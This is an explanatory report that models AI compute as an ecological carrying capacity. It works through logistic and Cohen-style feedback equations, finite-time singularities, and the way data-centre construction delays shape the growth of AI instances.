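# Computing power as a carrying capacity that AI growth itself expands

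## What would a carrying capacity be for AI systems?

In ecology, the carrying capacity of an environment is the largest population that its resources can sustain. A pasture, for example, can feed only so many sheep. The idea has a fairly direct counterpart in artificial intelligence. A running AI model occupies computing hardware, and the world has a limited amount of that hardware at any one time, so the stock of AI chips caps the number of AI systems that can work at once. The stock is growing fast, though, and revenue from existing AI systems funds some of the new chips.

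Ecologists usually describe growth towards a carrying capacity with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, and dN/dt is how fast it changes. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the rate at which the population grows when nothing limits it, and K is the carrying capacity. On its own, rN would give exponential growth. The term in brackets slows that growth as N rises. It is close to 1 while N is small compared with K and falls to 0 as N reaches K. If N exceeds K, the term becomes negative and the population shrinks.

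Take a population of 10 with r = 0.5 per year and K = 1,000:

| N | Brake (1 − N/K) | Members added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 125 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 45 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 5 |

Growth speeds up until the population reaches 500, half of K, and then slows down. The population reaches this inflection point after (1/r) × ln(K/N₀ − 1) years, where N₀ is the starting population. Here that is about 9.2 years. The second half of the curve mirrors the first, which gives the curve its S shape.

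The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process*, hardly anyone used it until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920. It closely matched the US population from 1790 to 1920. According to the same entry, populations often follow the curve even when its assumptions fail, which has led people to wrongly regard it as a universal law.

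The most important assumption here is that K, the carrying capacity, is a constant. OpenStax's calculus textbook defines carrying capacity as the maximum population that an environment can sustain indefinitely. In the equation, K is set from outside, stays fixed for the whole period under study, and cannot be changed by the population. Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, traces the term to shipping in the 1840s, when it meant the cargo that a steamship could hold. A fixed number makes sense for a ship. Sayre objects that later users kept the number fixed when they applied the concept to rangeland, wildlife and finally humanity, though it fit each of these less well than the last.

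Eugene Odum, the ecologist whose 1953 textbook attached the name "carrying capacity" to K, told readers not to predict a maximum from the S-curve unless they were sure the capacity would stay largely unchanged. He cited a logistic fit by Pearl in which world population would level off at 2,645 million. World population passed that figure in the 1950s and now exceeds 8 billion.

### Counting AI instances

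Applying this equation to AI requires deciding what counts as one member of the population. Deployed models are a poor unit because one large model can use as much hardware as many small ones. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead define an AI instance as the amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a chosen reference model. A larger model then counts as several instances, and the size of the population measures computing power rather than the number of products on the market.

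Lo and Zhao needed the definition for a model of when natural selection among AI systems would favour behaviour that helps humans. In that model, instances earn revenue that can finance further instances. Each AI generation is the previous one multiplied by a growth factor, which depends on shocks and on human support, and the basic growth equation has no hardware ceiling. A ceiling in the same units is easy to write down:

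K = H × u / q

H is installed compute, the total computing power of AI chips in service. A fraction u of it is used to run models rather than to train them or do research, and q is the compute that one instance needs.

The usual unit for H is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the AI industry, calculates it in its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

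Here is an example with invented round numbers:

- installed compute, H: 15 million H100-equivalents
- share that runs models, u: 40%
- compute per instance, q: half an H100-equivalent

That leaves 6 million H100-equivalents for running models, and K is 12 million instances. If H doubles, K doubles. K can also grow without new chips: if operators move hardware from training to serving customers, raising u from 40% to 60%, K rises to 18 million.

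The uncertainty in H is tolerable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative chip sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were in service if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. For u, there is a rough figure for one company. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about 44% of them to run models.

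Most of the difficulty is in estimating q. The same Epoch AI article tries to convert OpenAI's hardware into "human-equivalent digital workers", and the result depends heavily on the method. If a worker is someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, the hardware amounts to about 80 million workers. An estimate based on the number of tokens (word fragments) GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take a person an hour gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Dividing by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI settles on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An AI instance in Lo and Zhao's sense is a less ambitious unit than a worker, which is an advantage.

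Direct measurements of q exist for particular models and chips. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents and raised the number of simultaneous agents until the system could no longer run each one at a target speed. A lower target lets a system serve more agents. Nvidia reports from this benchmark that one of its GB300 chips sustained 57.5 agents running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, against 1.4 on its older H200. A GB300 does arithmetic only about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, so the same number of H100-equivalents supported roughly 16 times as many agents on the newer hardware. Some of that gap probably reflects tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

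Lo and Zhao's definition equates a set amount of computing power with the amount that one copy of the reference model needs, which holds only while efficiency stays constant. It is cleaner to hold q fixed, so that N and K follow the hardware, and to treat better chips and software as increasing the work each instance does. These gains are large enough to count separately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

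If q is fixed, the growth rate of K does not depend on its value. An analyst can be wrong about the number of instances by a factor of a hundred and still get the growth rate of K right, provided the estimates of H and u are sound.

### Why the running population keeps up with the hardware

Deer in Kentucky, in OpenStax's worked example, double every three years when they have plenty to eat and nobody hunts them. AI instances do not need to grow up. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured how long common serving software takes to start a model from disk: around 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at about 70 billion, and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Even that is mostly poor housekeeping in the software. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, copied the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters to several machines in a rack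 at once in about 0.32 seconds, where the existing method took 87. (Their figure covers loading the weights and leaves out the other steps of starting up.)

If every running copy of an AI system could start another in five minutes, one copy could become ten million in 24 doublings, or two hours. Nobody can build enough chips for ten million copies that quickly, so the scarce input for AI is hardware to run the copies on.

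A little algebra gives the consequence. Let K grow at a steady rate g, and let x = N/K be the fraction of capacity in use. The logistic equation then becomes

dx/dt = x[r(1 − x) − g]

and, as long as r is larger than g, x settles at 1 − g/r. Hardware that triples every year has g of about 1.1. A population that could double every month has r of about 8.3, so it would end up filling 87% of capacity. With a doubling time of five minutes, the unfilled part is less than two thousandths of one percent. In both cases N ends up growing at the rate g. The intrinsic growth rate affects how closely N trails K, and has no influence on the pace after that.

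An AI population that reached a fixed ceiling would probably stop growing more abruptly than a population that follows the logistic S-curve. Animal populations slow well before their limit because crowded animals go hungry and breed less, but a scheduler in a data centre can fill the last free chip about as quickly as the first. The closest equivalent to crowding is a rise in price. Epoch AI noted that the rental price of an hour on an AI chip rose roughly 30% in the first months of 2026 as supply tightened.

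### Capacity, demand and use

This all assumes that somebody wants the instances. K is the number of instances the hardware could run, and demand is the number customers will pay for at the going price. N, the number actually running, cannot exceed either, so it roughly equals the smaller of the two.

Data-centre planners already treat hardware as a limit on the number of running model instances. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) models this number as the number needed to serve incoming requests at each moment, up to a cap that depends on the machines available. Beyond the cap, users wait longer or requests go unserved. Demand also varies by the hour, and an operator who buys enough hardware for the afternoon peak will have idle chips at night. The number of instances running at a given moment (N) can therefore be well below the carrying capacity (K), even in a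 business that is short of capacity.

Rough global figures exist for all three quantities, in tokens per second. For Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the researchers took the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and calculated what they could produce while running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The answer was 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests and 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI assumed that each user expects at least 35 tokens per second, so those totals correspond to at most about 570 million and 14 million simultaneous sessions. (The 40-fold spread comes purely from the amount of text that the model has to keep in view, which is another reason to fix the reference task before quoting a K.)

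The researchers estimated that demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta. Google, probably the largest single producer of tokens, has said that it handles 1.2 billion per second, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 130 million of those are output.

The ranges for capacity and demand overlap, so the binding limit depends on the kind of work. Capacity exceeded demand for short requests, but demand may already have exceeded capacity for long agentic sessions. When hardware runs short, prices rise or sellers ration until the remaining demand fits. Anthropic, for example, cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI's proxies suggest that demand is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity. The proxies are loose, but they support treating hardware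 as the binding limit for now. If demand stalled, N would fall behind K however many chips the industry installed.

### How K can grow

Ranchers have never quite treated carrying capacity as fixed. Sayre describes American range scientists of the 1890s who accepted that a rancher could raise the "actual" capacity of land with new planting, artificial water sources or emergency forage. For AI, there are three routes by which K can rise:

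- **Outside investment.** Companies and lenders pay for chips and data centres with money that AI did not earn, such as profits from advertising. K rises whatever N happens to be.
- **Revenue from AI.** Customers pay for the work of running instances, and the operators spend part of the proceeds on hardware. More instances bring in more money, and so more capacity later.
- **AI labour.** AI systems do some of the work of designing chips and building data centres and, in the furthest case, of constructing and running the factories.

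A company's K and the world's K can change separately. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents belonging to the rival developer xAI. The deal raised Anthropic's capacity without changing the world's. K for AI as a whole rises only with new hardware or when a larger share of existing hardware is used to run models.

The logistic equation still works when outside investment expands capacity, with the constant K replaced by a K that changes independently of N, and N follows it. Revenue and labour change the mathematics more deeply, because K then depends on N and the population raises its own limit. Such a population might level off, grow exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially, depending on how much capacity each additional instance adds. Whether a forecast can treat K as given depends on how large that amount is in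 2026. That amount also matters for people, because in Lo and Zhao's model the effect of AI on human numbers, good or bad, strengthens as AI instances become more abundant relative to humans.

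## What happens to a logistic model when the population raises its own limit?

If AI revenue or AI labour adds hardware, the carrying capacity K depends on the population N, and the logistic equation needs a second equation for how K changes. The mathematical ecologist Joel Cohen published a well-known one in 1995, in an article on how many humans the Earth can support. Miller's exercises for mathematics students, *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, explain the intuition by quoting George Bush: "every human being represents hands to work, and not just another mouth to feed". Extra people eat, but they also clear land and dig wells, so the number the Earth can feed may rise as the population grows.

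### Cohen's model

Cohen wrote two equations:

dN/dt = rN(K − N)

dK/dt = c × dN/dt

In the first equation, growth depends on the size of the population and on the number of free places, K − N. The second equation ties capacity to population, so that K rises by c each time N rises by one. Cohen called c the Condorcet parameter. According to Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, the name refers to Condorcet's optimism that human ingenuity would solve the problems of a growing population. "Feedback coefficient" is a plainer name. Each newcomer takes one place and creates c places, so the number of free places changes by c − 1. The model's behaviour therefore depends on whether c is less than, equal to or greater than 1.

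DASIL, a data laboratory at Grinnell College that offers the model as a spreadsheet, considers a value between 0 and 1 the most realistic for humans. A value above 1 would require increasing returns to labour, for example if doctors cured diseases better when more of them worked together. With a negative value, each additional person lowers the number of people the environment can support.

Cohen explained the mathematics in a footnote. Here are the steps in full:

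1. Because dK/dt is always c times dN/dt, the changes in K and N since the start are in the same ratio, so K = K₀ + c(N − N₀).
2. Subtracting N gives the number of free places: K − N = (K₀ − cN₀) − (1 − c)N.
3. Putting this into the first equation, with A short for K₀ − cN₀, leaves an equation in N alone:

dN/dt = rN[A − (1 − c)N]

The earlier example, with a population of 10, a capacity of 1,000 and r = 0.5 per year, fits this equation once r is rescaled. Growth per member in Cohen's equation is r(K − N), so his r is a yearly rate per unit of unused capacity, and the matching value is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. With c = 0, the equation then gives exactly the same curve as in the earlier example.

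**c below 1.** A factor of 1 − c comes out of the bracket:

dN/dt = r(1 − c)N[A/(1 − c) − N]

This is a logistic equation with a constant ceiling of (K₀ − cN₀)/(1 − c). The population still follows an S-curve but levels off higher up. With c = 0.5, the ceiling in the example is 1,990, about double the original. It roughly doubles because a newcomer who fills one free place creates half a place more, filling that half creates a quarter, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. In general, each place that comes from outside eventually supports 1/(1 − c) members.

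That multiplier becomes very touchy as c approaches 1. The ceiling is 9,910 at c = 0.9 and 99,010 at c = 0.99. An analyst who knew c only to the nearest tenth could not put a useful number on the ceiling in this range, although the curve is still logistic. (The formula also covers negative values. At c = −0.5 the population stops at 670.)

**When c equals 1**, the term in N drops out of the bracket. Each addition to the population raises the limit by one, so the number of free places stays at its initial 990 and dN/dt = r(K₀ − N₀)N. Growth is then exponential, here at a rate of 0.495 per year, and the population doubles every 1.4 years.

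**c above 1.** Now the number of free places rises as the population grows. Growth per member is proportional to that number, so it rises too, without any limit, and the solution reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Integrating the equation puts the date at

t* = ln[(K₀ − N₀)/((c − 1)N₀)] / [r(K₀ − cN₀)]

For c = 1.5 this is 10.7 years. (The formula is a fresh derivation from Cohen's equations rather than a quotation from his article.)

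### The same feedback in the standard equation

Cohen uses rN(K − N) instead of the usual logistic form, rN(1 − N/K). Miller notes the difference and says the results are qualitatively the same. This is true while K is constant, because dividing by K then only rescales r, but when K changes, the two forms can give qualitatively different results.

The derivation below is also a fresh one. Substituting K = A + cN into the standard equation gives

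dN/dt = rN × [A − (1 − c)N] / (A + cN)

The numerator is the same as Cohen's bracket, so for c below 1, growth stops at the same ceiling as before, (K₀ − cN₀)/(1 − c). The population reaches it more slowly because it closes the last part of the gap at a rate of r(1 − c), and the curve is no longer a symmetrical S.

At c = 1, the equation becomes dN/dt = rNA/(A + N). As N grows large, this rate approaches the constant rA, so the population's growth becomes nearly linear. In the example, it gains about 495 members a year.

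When c is above 1, the fraction tends to (c − 1)/c, and growth approaches an exponential with rate r(1 − 1/c). For c = 1.5, that rate is 0.167 per year, or a doubling about every four years. No value of c produces a singularity.

| c | Cohen's form, year 10 | Cohen's form, year 20 | Standard form, year 10 | Standard form, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 996 | 600 | 996 |
| 0.5 | 840 | 1,971 | 665 | 1,810 |
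| 1 | 1,412 | 199,000 | 723 | 3,983 |
| 1.5 | 4,498 | infinite at 10.7 years | 773 | 8,257 |

At year five, all eight populations are still between 110 and 124.

Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, studied an equation of the standard type in which capacity is A + BN and the effect of N arrives late. They found the same ceiling for a coefficient between 0 and 1. From 1 upwards they found unlimited growth, which they describe as exponential on average. That seems slightly too strong for the borderline case, because at exactly 1 the long-run growth is linear. (A delay makes the line less steep but does not bend it.)

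The two forms differ in how fast each member can multiply. Suppose that c is 1.5 and the example population has reached a million, so K is about 1.5 million and half a million places are free. In Cohen's form, growth per member depends on the number of free places, and each member produces 250 more members a year. In the standard form, it depends on the free share of capacity, which is a third, and each member produces 0.17 a year. Growth per member can never exceed r in the standard form, but it has no upper bound in Cohen's.

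Other derivations of an explosion rest on the same choice. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, took Cohen's form and assumed that capacity rises as a power of population greater than 1. Growth per member then rises with N, and the population becomes infinite in finite time. In the standard equation, the same assumption makes N/K shrink towards zero, so the population ends up growing exponentially at r, the fastest rate at which its members can reproduce.

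The standard form is the safer choice for organisms, because a deer can't have 250 fawns a year no matter how much empty land there is. Even if c is above 1, a singularity that appears in only one of the two forms of the logistic equation is weak evidence that a real population would explode.

### Newcomers who add less and less

A constant c is also a strong assumption, since the ten-thousandth well-digger probably adds less water than the tenth. In a second version of the model, Cohen set c = L/N, so that each newcomer adds less capacity than the last. Stutz describes L as the population size at which an additional brain or pair of hands stops bringing an economy of scale. Each newcomer adds room for more than one person while N is smaller than L, and for less than one once N is larger.

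With c = L/N the second equation integrates to

K = K₀ + L × ln(N/N₀)

Each doubling of the population now adds the same amount to capacity, about 0.69L, while the increase in the population itself gets larger each time. The population therefore eventually catches up, and growth stops where N = K₀ + L × ln(N/N₀). Miller asks students whether Cohen was right that the long-run outcome does not depend on r. He was, because r does not appear in the equation for this ceiling. The standard form has the same ceiling, since growth in both forms stops when N equals K.

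Suppose L is 500 in the running example. The first newcomer adds about 50 places. When the population reaches 500, c has fallen to 1. Growth stops at about 3,995, when each newcomer adds an eighth of a place.

Cohen's own illustration starts in the year 1 and counts people in billions, with these values:

- initial population, N₀: 0.252
- initial capacity, K₀: 0.252789
- growth parameter, r: 0.0014829
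- threshold, L: 3.7

The Earth therefore starts with only 789,000 free places, and in the model the world population grows by about 300 people in the first year. But each new person creates nearly 15 places, so the number of free places rises and growth accelerates for many centuries. Growth per person peaks when the population reaches L, 3.7 billion, and the population levels off at about 15.5 billion.

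Population growth in the model peaks at a little under 1% a year, while actual growth peaked at 2.1% in the late 1960s, so the model's values are best read as an illustration. Stutz says Cohen offered the model in that spirit, but objects that its value of r is far below the rate at which humans can reproduce. That comparison is shaky because Cohen's r is a rate per year per billion free places, while the biological figure is a rate per year. Stutz also objects that a population in the model can never lose capacity it has gained. This objection is harder to answer because real capacity wears out, and chips wear out faster than farmland.

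The second version matters for AI because it combines faster-than-exponential growth with a ceiling. A population can have c above 1 for most of its history and still level off. A measurement of c = 1.5 for AI in 2026 would apply only to the next few instances, and growth could still level off later.

### Capacity that the existing population builds

In both of Cohen's versions, only population growth adds capacity. That is an odd assumption for computing, because a data centre that runs the same number of AI instances in June as in May still earns money in June, and its operator can spend it on chips.

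The standard equation also allows implausibly fast growth. If an AI population can double every five minutes and c is just 1.01, the population and its hardware both double about every eight hours in the long run. This is possible because the equation adds capacity the moment a newcomer appears, whereas making chips and building data centers takes time.

A better equation for computing lets the whole existing population add capacity continuously:

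dK/dt = sN^φ

The returns exponent φ sets how building speed changes with population. Doubling the population doubles the building speed when φ = 1, multiplies it by about 1.4 when φ = 0.5, and multiplies it by about 2.8 when φ = 1.5. The constant s sets the overall pace. When φ = 1, s is the number of places that one instance adds per year.

Because N stays close to K for AI, replacing one with the other costs little accuracy. This leaves

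dN/dt = sN^φ

Let g be the growth rate at the start, which equals sN₀^(φ − 1). For any φ other than 1 the solution is

N = N₀ × [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

When φ is below 1, the population follows a power law in the long run, growing as the square of time if φ = 0.5 and as the tenth power if φ = 0.9. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the population never levels off, because the equation doesn't include chips wearing out or any other loss of capacity. At φ = 0, the population has no effect on capacity, which rises in a straight line, as it would if outside investors added the same number of chips every year.

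When φ equals 1, growth is exponential at the rate s. Lo and Zhao's basic growth equation, in which each AI generation is a multiple of the one before, is an example of this case as long as the multiple is constant.

When φ is above 1, the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero at t* = 1/[(φ − 1)g], and the population reaches infinity then. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, give this solution in a survey of population models.

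Suppose that the example population has filled its 1,000 places and is now building at a rate of 500 places a year, so g is 0.5 in every row:

| φ | Population after 10 years | Population after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 12,250 | 36,000 |
| 0.9 | 57,700 | 1.02 million |
| 1 | 148,000 | 22 million |
| 1.1 | 1.02 million | infinite |
| 1.5 | infinite at 4 years | – |

When φ is above 1, the building equation produces a singularity under both Cohen's form and the standard one, as long as the population fills new capacity as it appears. For AI, the main question is therefore the value of φ.

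*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses a close relative of this equation in one of its case studies. It assumes that the capital behind computing hardware grows as a power of itself, minus depreciation, and derives a singularity when the power is greater than 1. The power is an assumption, so the result doesn't show which row of the table a real chip industry belongs in.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) offers an economic argument that helps more. If doubling all the inputs to production that an economy can accumulate, such as machines, more than doubles output, then output heads for infinity at a finite date. But when an input can no longer grow with the rest, growth can drop from faster than exponential to slower than exponential. For compute, this makes φ = 1 a natural starting point, because twice as many instances, with twice as many chip factories and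 power stations, should be able to build about twice as much. If electricity or factory space cannot keep up, φ falls below 1. If larger scale also brings better methods, φ could rise above 1.

Falling prices for AI work also lower φ, at least where revenue pays for new hardware. In an invented case, operators spend a fixed share of their revenue on hardware, and the price of an instance's work falls by about 1% whenever the number of instances, N, rises by 2%. Revenue then grows only as the square root of N, and φ is 0.5. Cheaper hardware raises φ. If the cost of a chip fell by 29% with each doubling of the installed stock, the two effects would cancel and φ would return to 1. φ therefore depends on the market as well as the technology, and it could change within a few years.

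### Reading a finite-time singularity

It may seem strange that a finite equation can produce infinity on a particular date. Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, explain it through doubling times. An exponential always takes equally long to double. When φ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With φ = 1.5 the example population needs 1.17 years for its first doubling, then 0.83, then 0.59, and each wait is 71% of the one before. Infinitely many such waits add up to exactly four years. (Their printed formula for the critical date has the factor φ − 1 in the numerator, which looks like a slip. It belongs in the denominator.)

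Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test. His subject is AI capability rather than the number of instances, but the mathematics carries over. Suppose that dN/dt = f(N), where f is positive throughout. The time needed to add one more member is then roughly 1/f(N), and the time needed to reach infinity is the integral

t* = ∫ dN/f(N), from N₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite, which is why the two logistic forms give different results. With c above 1, f grows like N² in Cohen's form, and the integral of 1/N² is finite. In the standard form, f grows only like N, and the integral of 1/N is infinite.

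Ord uses the test to separate faster-than-exponential growth from growth that reaches a singularity, which earlier models tended to merge. If f(N) = N × ln N, the population grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so it never reaches a singularity. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential. The formula sN^φ cannot produce this case, because it gives plain exponential growth at φ = 1 and a singularity at any higher φ. Evidence that AI capacity was growing faster than exponentially would therefore not be enough to show that a singularity lay ahead, even in the model.

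Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and Johansen and Sornette call singularities idealisations that signal a change of regime. The model has to fail before t*. In the example with φ = 1.5, each doubling from the second onwards takes less than a year, so if a data centre takes a year to build, the population cannot follow the curve beyond roughly 2,000. More generally, Ord points out that a singularity requires the time around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. He also warns against dismissing the model because it eventually fails. The curve might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of growth, and the population could reach a very high number before it stops growing.

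The date of the singularity is hard to pin down when φ is near 1. With the same starting growth rate, it comes after 4 years at φ = 1.5, 20 years at 1.1 and 200 years at 1.01. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it needs φ to be exactly 1, but a population with φ slightly above or below 1 looks exponential for a long time. After five years, the example population is 9,300 with φ = 0.9, 12,200 with φ = 1 and 17,800 with φ = 1.1. Ordinary uncertainty about the number of chips in service could hide much of that difference.

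The growth rate is more sensitive to φ than the size of the population is. It starts at 0.5 per year in all three cases, and by year five it has fallen to 0.40 with φ = 0.9 and risen to 0.67 with φ = 1.1. But a surge of outside investment can raise the growth rate in the same way, so estimating φ from the growth curve requires first working out how much of the new capacity the existing AI population paid for or built.

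## How do construction delays and worn-out chips change the curve?

In the equations so far, new capacity is usable immediately and lasts forever. This is why an AI population with a feedback coefficient of only 1.01 could double every eight hours. If each new place takes a year to build, the same population needs about 70 years to double.

### Growth in steps

In their 2009 model, Yukalov and colleagues make capacity depend on the population as it was one construction delay ago:

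K(t) = A + B × N(t − τ)

A is the capacity that exists without the population's help, and the second term is what the population has added. N follows the standard logistic equation with this moving K. Measuring time in units of 1/r and rescaling the population turns A and B into a and b:

dx/dt = x − x²/[a + b × x(t − τ)]

Here x is the rescaled population, and b is the same feedback coefficient as c. The population settles at a/(1 − b) when b is between 0 and 1 and grows without limit when b is 1 or more, just as it does without a delay. With a long delay, however, the population changes in steps, each lasting about as long as the delay.

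The plateaus appear because the population fills its capacity much faster than new capacity arrives. Suppose N has just reached K. The capacity that this larger population funds is still under construction, so N stays flat. After one construction delay, that capacity opens, N rises to the new K almost at once, and it stays flat again until the next addition opens.

If copying is fast enough to ignore, each plateau follows from the one before:

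next plateau = A + b × last plateau

Once the population is large, A has little effect and each plateau is about b times the last. The population therefore multiplies by b every τ years, an average growth rate of ln(b)/τ. This formula was derived for this report; the 2009 paper shows by simulation, for b = 2 and b = 5, that average growth is exponential. Growth is somewhat slower when copying takes longer. With b = 2.5, a one-year delay and a population that could double every month, the rate is 0.81 per year instead of the 0.92 given by the formula.

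The earlier example had 10 members and a capacity of 1,000. If b is now 2.5 and copying takes minutes, A is 975.

| Plateau | Population | Years, if τ = 1 | Years, if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| 2nd | 3,475 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| 3rd | 9,663 | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| 4th | 25,131 | 3–4 | 6–8 |
| 5th | 63,803 | 4–5 | 8–10 |
| 10th | 6.3 million | 9–10 | 18–20 |

In the long run, the population grows 2.5-fold a year with the one-year delay and about 1.6-fold with the two-year delay. For growth with the two-year delay to match the 2.5-fold rate, b would have to be 6.25.

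A plateau that has lasted only one delay is weak evidence of a final limit. A logistic curve fitted during the first plateau would fit very well and give a ceiling of 1,000, but the population stays at 1,000 throughout the first delay whether b is 0, 0.5 or 2.5. The actual ceiling is 1,000 if b is 0 and 1,990 if b is 0.5. The sizes of the rises are more informative, because each rise is b times the one before. The first two rises after the plateau are 2,475 and 6,188 if b is 2.5, and 495 and 248 if b is 0.5. Two rises are enough to estimate b, as long as outside investment holds steady in the meantime.

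### Delays and singularities

A fixed delay also removes the singularity from the building equation. With the delay included, the equation is

dK/dt = s × N(t − τ)^φ

where φ is the returns exponent. The places that open this year depend on last year's population, which was finite, so this year's population is finite too, and the same holds for every later year. When φ is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential: in the long run, the logarithm of the population is multiplied by about φ in each delay. But it never reaches infinity. With φ = 1.5 and a one-year delay, the example population is only about 5,700 after four years, when the undelayed one became infinite.

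Some models have singularities that a delay can't prevent. *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2014) replaces the straight-line formula for capacity with an exponential one, exp(bx), where the original capacity is 1. Each newcomer then adds more capacity than the last, the reverse of Cohen's second version and an optimistic assumption for power stations. The value of b above which growth is unlimited falls from 1 to 1/e, or about 0.37. Below that threshold, the outcome can depend on the starting population. With b = 0.25, a population that starts below 8.6 times the original capacity levels off at 1.43 times that capacity, while one that starts above 8.6 times grows without limit.

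As long as members compete for places, this version has no singularities either. They appear only if members help each other multiply, so that crowding speeds up growth. For those cases, Yukalov and colleagues added random disturbances to the equation. Even weak noise moved the date of the singularity considerably, and runs with equally strong noise reached infinity on different dates. Noise mattered more than the length of the delay. They also tried to predict the date from the first stretch of growth without noise. In the 11 cases they tabulate, the prediction was between 14% and 64% too late. Anyone who extrapolates a date for an AI singularity faces both problems and also doesn't know which equation describes the growth.

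### When a population damages its own capacity

When b is negative, as when people clear a forest they depend on, a delay makes the population overshoot. With b = −0.5, the example population fills its 1,000 places, drops to 505 one delay later, recovers to about 753, and oscillates towards 670, the level it also reaches without a delay.

In the 2009 model, when b is below −1, the swings die away if the delay is short but grow until the population hits zero at a definite time if it is long. At b = −1.1, the threshold is a delay of 5.9 times 1/r, or 43 minutes for a population that doubles every five minutes. Any real construction delay would be longer than that, so the population would fall to zero.

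The 2014 paper, however, treats these sudden deaths as artefacts of the straight-line formula, which lets capacity fall to zero and below. With the exponential formula, capacity stays positive. The population survives below the original capacity, although strong damage and a long delay can make it swing forever between almost zero and nearly full capacity.

Local opposition might create mild negative feedback for AI growth, if each new data centre makes the next one harder to approve. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count at least 12 US states with bills to freeze construction by April 2026. They find that the freezes mostly concern places where hardly anyone planned to build, so the effect so far looks small.

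### How long building takes

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, grew in steps. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline that relies heavily on satellite images, puts the start of land clearing in May 2024 and the opening of the first building in September 2025. Capacity rose from 127,000 H100-equivalents to 255,000 in December, stayed there for five months, and then doubled. By November 2026 all eight buildings were probably running, with a total of about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. These steps come from opening one or two buildings at a time and can happen without feedback from AI revenue, but a curve fitted in April 2026, during the five-month plateau, would have been just as misleading. World capacity grows more smoothly because sites open on different dates.

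Colossus 2, in Memphis, was built faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, its first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began, and the site passed a million H100-equivalents in about 16 months. The next table shows how much such differences in construction time would matter if b were 2.5, an invented value.

| Delay | Length | Growth per year if b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
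| Colossus 2, land clearing to first chips | 8 months | 4.0-fold |
| Abilene, land clearing to first building | 16 months | 2.0-fold |
| Abilene, land clearing to last building | 29 months | 1.5-fold |
| Average US wait for power | 4 years | 1.3-fold |

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the last figure to the property firm JLL and gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell alone. Some developers avoid the wait for grid power by generating their own on site, as at Colossus 2.

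Developers' schedules tend to be too short. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a site in New Jersey whose developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven, which they still consider very fast. They say a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Six of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the US had no capacity in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that five of them would be complete in late 2028, around three years after construction began.

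It is less clear whether τ gets longer as the industry grows. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an AI company needs about half a year to buy chips in bulk, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years if its order requires a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year to the delay, which would eventually make growth slower than exponential even if b stayed constant. If each step multiplies capacity by 2.5 and the first takes a year, five steps would take nine years instead of five.

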